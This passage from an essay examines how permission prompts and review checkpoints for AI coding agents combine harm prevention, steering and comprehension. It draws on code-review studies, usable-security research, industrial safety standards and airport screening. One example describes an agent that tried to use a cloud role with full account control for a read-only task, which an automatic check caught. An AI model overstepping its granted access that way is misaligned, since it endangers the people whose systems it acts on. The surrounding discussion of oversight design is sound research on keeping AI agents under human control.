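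Something would still have to decide which requests are dangerous enough to get the distinctive prompt. If the harness puts it on too many harmless commands, users will get used to it. If the harness leaves a destructive command in the ordinary layout, users may assume the command is safe and check it even less carefully than before.

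## What code review shows about approvals with several purposes

Programmers were combining several purposes in one approval long before they had agents. Developers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which others review before someone merges it into the main version. The reviewer looks for faults, judges whether the change takes the right approach, learns how the new code works, and then gives a single approval. Researchers have studied code review for decades, and in some experiments they varied what people looked for in the same material.

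*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google reviews code. The programmer compares the new code with the old line by line, looks at the results of automatic checks, and sends the change to a reviewer. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the programmer replies or revises the code. When they have dealt with every comment, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), and the programmer can normally add it to the shared code.

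### What reviewers expect and what they find

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) compared what Microsoft's developers wanted from code review with what they got. The researchers watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by topic.

Among the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, and 39% gave improvements that don't affect correctness, such as making code easier to read. Fewer gave better solutions (17%), team awareness (9%) or passing on knowledge (8%). The shares add up to more than 100%, so some programmers must have given more than one main reason. These reasons correspond roughly to the three jobs of an approval click. Finding defects is closest to harm prevention, better solutions to steering, and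 passing on knowledge to comprehension.

Of the review comments, 29% suggested improvements and 14% pointed out defects. Most of the 78 comments about defects were about small logic errors, and only five were about security. The code may have had few serious faults, so the low count doesn't prove that reviewers missed any. But several interviewees complained that reviewers look for easy problems, and one senior developer had often seen people comment on formatting while missing security issues. Formatting comments take little effort and show that the reviewer has done something, so reviewers could favor them over harder checks, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

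One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Reviews would also ensure that more than one person knew each part of the code. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) lists style, proper tests and security as benefits that the company discovered later. Google therefore added safety to a check it had designed for understanding.

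Developers can value code review even if it rarely catches a fault. Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 Google developers about a recent review. All of them agreed that code review at the company was valuable, but only two said the comments on their change had found a bug. The sample is small and many of the changes were probably minor. Still, people's satisfaction with an approval step is weak evidence that it prevents harm.

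### Understanding comes before fault-finding and after it

Bacchelli and Bird also asked programmers how much they needed to understand a change for each purpose. Finding defects required the most understanding, closely followed by suggesting better solutions, while improving readability required much less. This could explain why comments about improvements were so common. Unfamiliar files took longer to review, according to 91% of the programmers. Reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, according to 82%, who mostly described it as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults.

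Reviewers gain some of this understanding during the review. Questions and answers about what a change did, and why, were the second most common type of comment at Microsoft. The longer developers had worked at Google, the more files they had edited or reviewed, and this total was clearly larger than the number they had edited. Developers in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers need to ask fewer questions as authors learn the codebase. But nobody tested what these developers understood, and having seen a file is weak evidence of knowing how it works.

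If reviewing code teaches people about it, and knowing the code helps them find faults, comprehension and harm prevention can support each other over many reviews. Separating them completely could therefore make the safety check worse. A reviewer who only has to decide whether deleting the test folder is dangerous still needs to know what the files are for, and someone who has followed the work is more likely to know.

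### Telling reviewers to look for security faults

A reviewer who understands a change may still not think about danger. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a simple instruction helps. In the study, 150 people, most of them software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two security faults. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to an error log when a database request failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

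The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two received the same instruction and a checklist, one with 22 questions and the other with only the seven relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed towards the two faults.

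| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that the instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of faults found, counting both faults together, rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5. The checklists made no reliable difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

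This is the closest evidence so far that an all-purpose approval weakens harm prevention. The groups reviewed the same code, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for reviewing time, so the instructed reviewers did not do better just because they worked longer. Reviewers without instructions most often said they had missed the logged password because they were focused on something other than security. One said they had been thinking about structure and readability.

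The instruction may have worked partly by raising people's expectations. Someone who learns that researchers are interested in security will suspect there is a fault to find, and people catch more of what they expect to see. If a prompt gave the same instruction every day and the code was nearly always safe, the effect could fade. Another reason for caution is that 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment didn't finish it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in reviewing code.

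The experiment also can't show what other problems reviewers miss when they focus on security. The researchers had removed other design and programming problems from the code, so there was little else to miss. They counted only the two planted faults, so it is unknown whether the instructed reviewers also raised more false alarms. In practice, a reviewer who concentrates on security might overlook code that is hard to read or no longer needed, and the team would lose some of the improvements that were the most common subject of comments at Microsoft.

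A team with two reviewers could reduce that drawback by giving the security instruction to only one of them. If the reviewers work independently and perform as they did in the experiment, the chance that at least one finds the logged password rises from about 6% when neither has instructions to 48% when one has the security instruction. The chance of finding the weak protection rises from 38% to 69%. One reviewer still looks at everything else, and the team needs no extra reviewers.

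Reviewers also need enough knowledge to recognise a fault, though. Across the three groups that looked for security faults, 38% of people still missed the weak protection, and their most common explanation was that they didn't know enough. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A user who doesn't recognise a destructive command has the same problem.

### Giving each reader one concern

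Researchers had already studied the division of concerns in software inspection, a slower and more formal predecessor of today's code review. In 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment in which teams of three, drawn from 48 graduate students, searched for faults in documents that specified what a program should do. Some teams used no particular method and some used a checklist. In others, each reader followed a "scenario", a set of steps for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions.

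Porter reports, in an account on the University of Maryland website, that readers with scenarios were no worse than the others at finding faults outside their assigned class. They were better at finding the faults their scenarios targeted, and checklists again did no better than reading without a method. Because every team had three readers, the comparison nearly holds human attention constant. It also addresses the question that Braz and colleagues left open, and suggests that a narrow focus need not make reviewers much worse at finding other faults.

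However, the benefit has not appeared consistently. Porter describes other groups' replications as consistent with the original findings, and Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professionals in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. But one of the replications Porter lists, by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio in 1997, found no evidence that scenarios improved performance.

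Basili and colleagues tried a related method with professional developers at NASA in 1996. Each reader took the viewpoint of someone who would use the document, such as a tester or a designer. Where there was a reliable difference, this method worked better than the developers' usual way of reading. It helped less with documents from NASA's own field than with general ones, possibly because the developers already had effective habits for familiar documents. If so, an experienced programmer might gain less than a beginner from a prompt that assigns a single concern.

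Readers in an inspection also had far more time than users have at a permission prompt. They followed a scenario that set out what to look for, in what order, and which questions to answer along the way. An agent's prompt could state one concern, such as whether anyone else uses these files, but a user couldn't work through a procedure that long before every command.

### How people review agent-written pull requests

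Agents now write many pull requests, and some of these get very little visible review. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same periods: those an agent submitted through its own account, those a person submitted after working with an agent, and ordinary human pull requests as a baseline. It also measured how much of each project's existing code the person had written. The table gives the results for merged pull requests, with shares calculated from the paper's counts.

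| Who submitted it | No comment or review from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 2% | 2.4 days |
| Person with an agent, among the project's main authors | 61% | 1.0 day |
| Person with an agent, no earlier code in the project | 87% | 0.2 days |
| Person alone, among the project's main authors | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Person alone, no earlier code in the project | 23% | 3.7 days |

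Overall, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with an agent had no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 20% of those that people wrote alone. Newcomers normally get the most feedback, but newcomers working with agents got the least.

Gao and colleagues suggest that people simply use agents for easy changes that need little discussion, but they did not test this. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) raises a similar possibility about agent-written pull requests with well-organised descriptions, which reviewers handle faster. The descriptions may save reviewers effort, but the changes may also be simpler or the code better.

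The way Gao and colleagues counted feedback may explain more of the gap. They left out comments by the person who submitted the pull request. If a developer spends an hour correcting an agent and then submits the result, those corrections are not counted, but they count as outside feedback if the agent submits the same work through its own account. This would help explain why almost every pull request from an agent's own account had feedback. A merge without comments could also follow a careful reading, because a maintainer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write.

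In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written pull requests with a sample of similar human-written ones and found a much smaller difference. Their counts imply that, in projects with both kinds, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. The two teams defined authorship and feedback differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, Duma and colleagues' result makes it less likely that people stop reviewing just because an agent wrote the code.

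Agent-written code seems to change what people do in these reviews more than whether they take part. People reviewed 17% of human-written pull requests without an AI reviewer, compared with 6% of agent-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Review of agents' work therefore includes more steering, and some of what looks like human scrutiny in the records is a person telling the agent what to do next.

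Other evidence also suggests that reviewers don't generally approve agents' work without scrutiny. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that projects accept agent-written pull requests significantly less often than human ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, a different team from the one that built the staging file system. Reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. These results fit with Gao and colleagues' findings if simple changes are approved without comment and the changes that people discuss are harder to settle.

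Developers say they are stricter with agents' work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they need more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If they still had doubts about a change, 44% would block it when it was AI-written and 19% when it was human-written. Respondents were also twice as likely to pause a review of AI-written code because nobody clearly owned the change. They may not behave this way under a deadline. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

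Controlled experiments allow a fairer comparison because people can review the same code under different labels. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no reliable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If most of the silent merges are easy changes, they may do little damage. The greater danger is in complicated changes, which people are worse at judging and which agents increasingly write.

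None of these studies assigned safety, steering and comprehension to separate reviewers. They describe how people use the combined approval when agents produce the code, but they don't show whether dividing it would work better.

### Separate gates on software platforms

Large software teams don't rely on the reviewer's approval alone. At Google, a change has to get through several other checks:

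- Automated tests and style checks run before the author can commit the change. If one fails, the author has to override it explicitly.
- Automatic analysers look for other problems in more than 30 languages. Their warnings appear beside the reviewers' comments but may not block the change.
- An owner of the affected files has to approve the change, unless the author is one.
- Someone with "readability" status, which covers the conventions for writing code, also has to approve it if the author lacks that status.

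Google also has specialist reviewers for areas such as security. Many projects outside the company have similar requirements. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, maintainers can require passing tests, a security scan and approval from designated code owners before anyone can merge a change. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, merges changes only after reviewers approve them and an automatic check confirms that they don't break the program.

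These arrangements separate the work less than you would expect from the number of gates. Sadowski and colleagues found that one reviewer usually satisfies both the ownership and readability requirements, and that fewer than a quarter of changes have more than one reviewer. Google has automated the checks that machines can do consistently, such as whether the tests pass, and left most of the remaining judgement to one person, who can then concentrate on whether the code makes sense instead of on formatting.

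The analysers also need a way to limit unhelpful warnings, so developers can click "Not useful" on any warning, and the company fixes or switches off analysers that collect too many of these clicks. Sadowski and colleagues consider this feedback critical to keeping developers' trust. Permission prompts could have a similar button, but users' opinions are less reliable there, because a warning about deleting a shared folder can seem useless until someone needs the files.

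Some purposes may not belong in the review. Google's developers disagreed about whether to discuss a change's design during code review, and some teams wanted to settle most of it beforehand. The disagreement caused friction, because a reviewer who rejects the whole approach at that stage also rejects finished work. Plan approval lets people judge an agent's approach before it starts work.

Projects are now adding rules about who is responsible for an agent's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, describes a survey by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, 118 of which had an AI policy. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use. These rules keep a person responsible for the change, but they can't ensure that the person understands it.

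The widespread use of separate gates is good evidence that teams find them practical. It is weaker evidence that separate gates work better than one thorough review. Companies adopted them gradually and for many reasons, and Sadowski and colleagues did not compare projects with and without them.

### Where the comparison with a permission prompt fails

A code reviewer has much more time than someone answering a permission prompt. At Google, the typical developer spends 2.6 hours a week reviewing four changes, and the typical change alters only 24 lines. A user may answer dozens of prompts in one session, with a few seconds for each. Reviewers can serve three purposes in half an hour, but users may not be able to do so in five seconds, so the success of combined code review doesn't show that a combined prompt can work.

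Reviewers also see more of what they are approving. A pull request shows every changed line, and the reviewer can run the code, question the author and wait for a revision. A command to run a setup script shows only the name of the script. If a merged change is wrong, the team can usually restore the earlier version, but a deleted folder may be unrecoverable once the user clicks approve.

The reviewer is different too. A colleague who reviews a pull request didn't write it and is usually under less pressure to finish it. A user who answers a prompt lacks that independence, because they set the task and want the result. But reviewers at Microsoft said the hardest part of their job was understanding why the author had made a change, and the user of an agent already knows what they asked for. The user should therefore be better placed than an outside reviewer to steer the work, but more likely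 to miss a danger in a command that would complete it.

People also learn less from permission prompts than from code review. A developer who reviews changes to the same program for a year sees how its parts fit together, and their colleagues learn from the discussion. Someone who approves the same test command 30 times learns almost nothing new about the program, and nobody else learns anything. Understanding can therefore help prevent harm in code review even if it doesn't in a series of permission prompts.

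Braz and colleagues' findings probably transfer best, because they concern what a person thinks to look for. A user who reads a prompt as a question about the task could overlook a danger for the same reason reviewers overlooked a logged password. But once those reviewers had the instruction, they could study the code for as long as they liked. A user with a few seconds might remember to look for danger but not have time to find it.

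## When one checkpoint can serve several purposes

Separating the three jobs has a drawback, because they depend on some of the same facts. A user who finds out that the test folder holds the only copy of a colleague's files learns that deleting it is dangerous, that archiving it would be better, and why a later test might need the files. The user has to find this out only once at a single checkpoint, but with separate checks they might have to look it up three times, or learn it at one check after giving the wrong answer at another.

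Every interruption also takes a fixed amount of time, because the user has to stop what they were doing and find their place again afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that this switching takes a minute and each question takes ten seconds. One prompt with three questions then takes a minute and a half, while three prompts at different times take three and a half minutes. Combining them saves time whenever switching takes any time at all. The interference that Jenkins and colleagues found between simultaneous jobs need not cancel this saving, because a single checkpoint can present its questions one after another.

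### Giving permission by choosing

An action that gives an instruction can sometimes also give permission, so the user doesn't need a separate prompt. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, calls this "security by designation" and uses the dialog box for opening a file as an example. On most desktop computers of the time, a program could already read all of the user's files, and the dialog box only told it which one the user wanted. Yee proposed that programs start with no access to the user's files, and that the operating system give a program access only to the file the user picked in the dialog box. The user would pick a file as before, but that choice would now also permit the program to use it.

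The alternative is "security by admonition", in which the computer warns the user or asks for confirmation, as a permission prompt does. The computer has incomplete information about what the user wants, so it can only estimate when to ask, and users who have already given an instruction learn to dismiss the question as an obstacle. Yee adds that people who grant access on their own initiative know why, but they may not when a program requests it.

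*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to cameras, location and other resources. An app can display the buttons, but only the operating system controls them. Clicking the camera button takes one photo and gives it to the app, which can't use the camera again without another click. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't make it appear just as the user is about to click something else. In two studies, with 139 and 186 people, this approach matched users' expectations better than the systems of the time.

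One of these buttons can grant several permissions at once, such as access to the camera and the user's location for a tagged photo. But the system offers only a fixed set of combinations, so an app that needs the camera can't bundle in access to everything else. A combined click is safe here because it grants a narrow set of permissions that the app can't expand.

An agent could use the same principle. If the user dragged "test_data_old" into the task, the harness could let the agent change only that folder. That one action would both steer the agent and limit the possible damage. Yang and colleagues found that automatic checkers made far fewer errors when the request stated its limits, which suggests that knowing the permitted folder would also help any later check.

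But a user who chooses a folder hasn't specified what the agent may do with it. Yee describes a similar problem with email attachments, where double-clicking could either open a document or run a program, and worms spread because people who meant to open a document ran a program instead. A user who drags in a folder to archive it would also permit its deletion, unless the system treats archiving and deleting as different actions.

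Timing is a harder problem, because an agent may need a file hours later that nobody had thought of when the task began, whereas a camera app takes the photo as soon as the user clicks. Roesner and colleagues found it more difficult to keep permissions narrow when access comes long after the user's action. Only 5% of the popular Android apps they studied needed permanent access of this kind, but agents are largely meant to work unattended. A user can also choose a folder without understanding what is in it, and so could still hand over the colleague's only copy.

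### Explaining the consequence at the prompt

When an agent has to ask, a better prompt can serve more than one purpose. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four prompts. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of which broke a restriction the user had set, for a total of 960 decisions. The first and plainest prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth and fullest contained the same facts as the log, but stated in one place the combined effect of those steps and the new action.

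| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer forbidden requests and understood more with each fuller prompt. This is the best evidence here that one checkpoint can serve both harm prevention and comprehension. However, the comprehension questions were about the pending action, so the result doesn't extend to understanding the finished work.

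Stating the consequence as well as showing the log may have helped little. After adjustment, the approval rate for forbidden requests was 7.9 percentage points lower when the prompt stated the consequence, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven out of 30 forbidden requests with either prompt. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, so even the favourable estimates need to be replicated.

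The larger problem is that the fullest prompt took twice as long as the plainest, and people found it more demanding. The extra time and effort are easy to justify when half the requests are forbidden, as they were in this study. At the rates in the table, using the fullest prompt instead of the plainest would stop one more forbidden request for every six or seven prompts and add less than two minutes in total. If only one request in 100 were forbidden, it would take about 324 prompts to stop one more. Users would spend an extra hour and a half on them and wrongly refuse about 19 more legitimate requests. Even this estimate is optimistic, because people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. A full explanation therefore makes sense for a few consequential requests, but not for every command.

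### Rules that return the decision to the user

Moving decisions away from the prompt does not always make them better. In Yan's experiment, standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval. Each participant in the rules group set one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

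The rules could have settled many decisions in advance, but most of them were set to "ask", so the average number of prompts fell only from 18 to 10.9. This did not reliably save time overall, because writing the rules took up much of the time saved on prompts.

Most of the failures then happened at the remaining prompts, where people approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules. "Allow" rules let through the other 15. People who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Some of that gap could arise because "never" rules had already blocked actions that people would have refused. But if those blocks count as refusals, 60% of the overreach still went ahead.

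Yan's experiment can't explain the rest of the gap. People who had set rules may have felt that they had already dealt with safety, and treated whatever still reached them as routine. If so, adding a separate mechanism weakened the check that remained. The categories may also have been too broad to settle in advance. That can't be the whole explanation, because both private-information actions were overreach, and 23 of the 35 rule-writers still chose "ask" for that category. But they didn't know which requests would come, and may have wanted the chance to approve one they would welcome.

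Participants reported a high level of control under every design, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a design protects the user. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the people assigned at random, where rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approving each action.

### Gaps between separate checks

A set of checks can fail even if each one works correctly. In Hossain and colleagues' auditor example, the agent had permission to send files, the auditor was an approved recipient and the file had an ordinary name. A check on any one of these would have found nothing wrong. The violation appeared only when someone connected the file to the agent's earlier steps.

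Dividing checks by purpose can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose the user approves a plan to archive test files that nobody has used for a year. An automatic safety check allows the agent to move the files because the move is reversible. A colleague reviews the finished code, sees that the tests pass, and merges it. None of these checks covers whether the oldest files are the reference results, because that question belongs partly to steering, partly to safety and partly to comprehension. One person responsible for the whole clean-up might also have missed the question, but would at least have seen the plan, the files and the tests together.

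People may also check less carefully when they know there is another check. The person approving the plan may expect the safety check to catch anything dangerous, while the final reviewer may assume that the user wanted the files moved. A team that uses separate checks therefore needs to state who is responsible for each one and who looks at how the parts fit together. Otherwise, adding checks could make the team feel safer even though nobody has examined the most important question.

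### What disappears with the prompts

Automatic review leaves a different gap, because it replaces only the safety check that a prompt could provide. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The automatic check is much better than the average tester at stopping dangerous commands, but users who no longer see each command lose a regular chance to follow what the agent is doing or notice that it has taken the wrong approach.

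How much they lose depends on whether they were using those chances. Users refused only 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report why. Some refusals were probably attempts to steer, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey cited misunderstood tasks more often than risky commands as a reason for stepping in. The refusal rate also misses any benefit to users who approved a prompt but interrupted the agent a few minutes later because they had seen an unexpected command.

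The case that people learned much from approval prompts is weaker, since even the students Balepur and colleagues studied, who could review each change, understood their programs poorly. Nobody seems to have compared users' understanding of the same work after manual approval and after automatic review. Losing the prompts may therefore have reduced understanding very little, but this is an inference from other settings.

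An automatic check can do some steering. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent assigned to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The check detected that the role went far beyond the request, which it could do because the mismatch was also dangerous. It would not flag a harmless mismatch, such as an agent sorting test files by age instead of by name.

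Users can replace some of the lost steering by interrupting the agent, as many experienced Claude Code users already do, but only if they are watching. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and its engineers receive finished pull requests in the morning. They can still reject the work, but by then the agent may have spent eight hours on the wrong approach.

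The finished work can also arrive faster than people can absorb it. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in organisations that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Heavier users may have been more likely to choose auto mode, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase. But if a team produces 25% more pull requests and spends the same total time reviewing, each one gets 20% less review time on average. Removing the prompts would then make the team rely more on final review while leaving less time to review each pull request.

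### Separate systems that share information

Chemical plants and refineries have long faced a similar choice. A control system keeps the temperature, pressure and flow where the operators want them, while a safety system shuts equipment down if a measurement passes a dangerous limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 (2003) requires the control system to be "separate and independent" to the extent needed to protect the safety system, unless the company builds both to the standard. The two systems may still exchange operating information if this doesn't compromise safety.

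The IEC's 2003 guidance on the standard explains the danger of sharing too much. Suppose one sensor measures the level in a tank for both the control system and the safety system. If the sensor wrongly reads low, the control system opens a valve to let in more liquid. The safety system should stop the tank from overfilling, but it relies on the same reading, so the fault that created the danger also disables the protection against it.

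A user's mistaken belief can also weaken a combined checkpoint. Someone who thinks the test folder is disposable will ask the agent to delete it and then approve the command when the prompt appears. The prompt gives them another chance to stop the deletion, but no other source of information about the folder. If two independent checks each miss 20% of dangerous actions, both miss the same action only 4% of the time. If half of each check's misses come from the same mistaken belief, both miss about 11%.

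The guidance also describes a useful form of sharing, in which the safety system has its own sensor and passes a copy of the reading to the control system. The control system compares that reading with its own, and a disagreement reveals that one of the sensors is faulty. An agent's harness could similarly show the user that the folder they called "old" changed yesterday, while a separate check independently determined whether to allow the deletion.

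Hossain and colleagues built something close to this, a program that supplied the facts for their fullest prompt and could also block forbidden actions without asking anyone. In 120 test runs that contained attacks, blocking cut the number in which one agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to six. The agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The researchers suggest that the program block clear violations and send uncertain cases to the user, with a note of what evidence is missing.

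The design still uses the same information to block actions and to explain them. If the program loses track of where a file's contents came from, it may both allow a forbidden action and give the user a reassuring explanation. When part of the agent's record was missing, the program detected 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. A user who checked the file directly would provide more independent protection than one who relied on the program's summary.

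Separation also makes the control system easier to change. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) notes that plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems. It says that running both on the same controller may have advantages, but may also take significant extra technical and organisational work. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to one of the committees that develop the standard, says that if one system does both jobs, the company has to treat all of it as a safety system, so even changing a target temperature requires formal approval.

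Users of agents often change their minds about methods and file names, but a rule such as "never touch a colleague's data" should rarely change. If both kinds of instruction go through the same prompt, a user who clicks "don't ask again" to speed up the work may also remove a safety limit. Making every such click as cumbersome as a safety decision would avoid this but make steering tedious.

Plant designers sometimes rely on a person for safety. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an operator who has to respond to an alarm as part of the safety system, and typically assumes that they will fail one time in ten. Its guidance says safety alarms should have a distinctive display and a simple written procedure, and that operators should be trained to respond to them. Anthropic's testers had none of these and missed the dangerous command 86% of the time. The tasks were very different,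 but the figures suggest that a person can be a useful safeguard only if the system around them is designed for it.

The comparison with plants is limited because an agent's safety check relies on information about what the user permitted, and any mistake in that information will carry over to the check. A plant's safety system can detect dangerous pressure without information about what the operators are trying to make. The IEC's guidance is less strict about shared equipment when its failure would not create a need for the safety system. By that test, a user could safely steer and learn at the same review of reversible edits, since a misunderstanding would only require rework. Deleting a folder that has no backup would need a check that doesn't depend on the same user's belief about what the folder contains.

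## Testing each purpose separately

Whether or not a team divides its checkpoint, it needs to know how well people do each job. The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure this. Suppose Ana and Ben each respond to the same 1,000 approval requests. Ten would cause serious damage, 60 would take the work off course, and 930 are fine.

| | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Off-course requests refused (of 60) | Fine requests refused (of 930) | Approval rate |
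|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 11 | 10 | 97% |
| Ben | 1 | 27 | 2 | 97% |

Ana misses 10% of the dangers, while Ben misses 90%. Ben is better at steering, catching 45% of the wrong turns compared with Ana's 18%. The table doesn't show whether either of them could explain what the agent did.

Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide. Ben answers 956 prompts correctly and Ana 940, because wrong turns outnumber dangers and Ben refuses fewer harmless requests. But if, as before, a disaster wastes 10,000 minutes, a wrong turn wastes 20 and a needless refusal wastes one, Ana's mistakes waste about 11,000 minutes and Ben's about 91,000.

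A company with real logs has a harder task because it doesn't know which requests belong in which column. It sees 970 approvals and has to guess how many were mistakes. Measuring misses requires showing users known dangers and wrong turns. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging human oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how demanding it is and how well they recover, not just by whether a product asks for approval.

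### Planting dangers among ordinary prompts

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button if they suspect something, and the system immediately shows them whether the threat was artificial.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these inserted threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more inserted threats also caught more real items. Scoring one standard deviation higher on inserted threats was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert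 test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the inserted threats. Inserted threats are therefore useful for comparing people or equipment, but they make detection look better than it is.

An agent's harness could plant dangerous commands in the same way and block them whatever the user answers, but the commands would have to look like the agent's own. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search images from an airport's system. About one in six of the inserted threats looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray, and badly aligned threats were easier to spot. The effect was small, and they estimated that removing the alignment problem would have raised the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to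 12.8%. A command to wipe a disk in the middle of a spelling correction would probably stand out more than a misaligned bomb. A better test would have the agent ask to delete a folder that plausibly belongs to the task but holds the only copy of something.

Each planted danger also needs a harmless counterpart, such as deleting a similar folder that has a backup. Otherwise, a user who refuses every deletion gets a perfect score. The airport data have this weakness because the system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke a different rule, such as the limit on liquids. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate a false alarm rate.

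The frequency of dangerous requests is the hardest thing to get right, because of the rare-target effect. If half the requests in a test are dangerous, users will probably miss fewer dangers and refuse more harmless requests than they would at work.

Planting dangers can also change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. Airports want their screeners to become more alert, so they keep planting dangers. A company that plants them for a month and then stops can expect its users to do worse afterwards than the test suggests. Planting also may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing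 Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### Better judgement or more caution

A new prompt can reduce misses just by making people refuse more of everything. As with the radiologists, sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) help distinguish this from better judgement. A user who refuses good and bad requests equally often has a d′ of zero, and a lower c means the user is more ready to refuse.

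In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the plainest prompt refused 54 of 120 forbidden requests and 10 of 120 legitimate ones. That gives:

d′ = z(54/120) − z(10/120) = −0.126 − (−1.383) ≈ 1.26

With the fullest prompt, people refused 91 forbidden requests and 17 legitimate ones, so d′ was about 1.77. The same calculation for all four prompts gives:

| What the prompt showed | d′ | c |
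|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, restriction and log | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With the fullest prompt, people were both better at telling forbidden requests from legitimate ones and readier to refuse. They caught 76% of the forbidden requests, compared with 45% with the plainest prompt, and refused 14% of the legitimate ones. If d′ had stayed at 1.26 while they refused that many legitimate requests, they would have caught about 57% of the forbidden ones. By this estimate, greater readiness to refuse accounts for about 12 points of the improvement and better judgement for the other 19.

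These figures are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the increase in d′ would run from about zero to 1.06. Each person made 12 decisions, so the decisions weren't independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater. The improvement is plausible, but a larger study is needed to test it.

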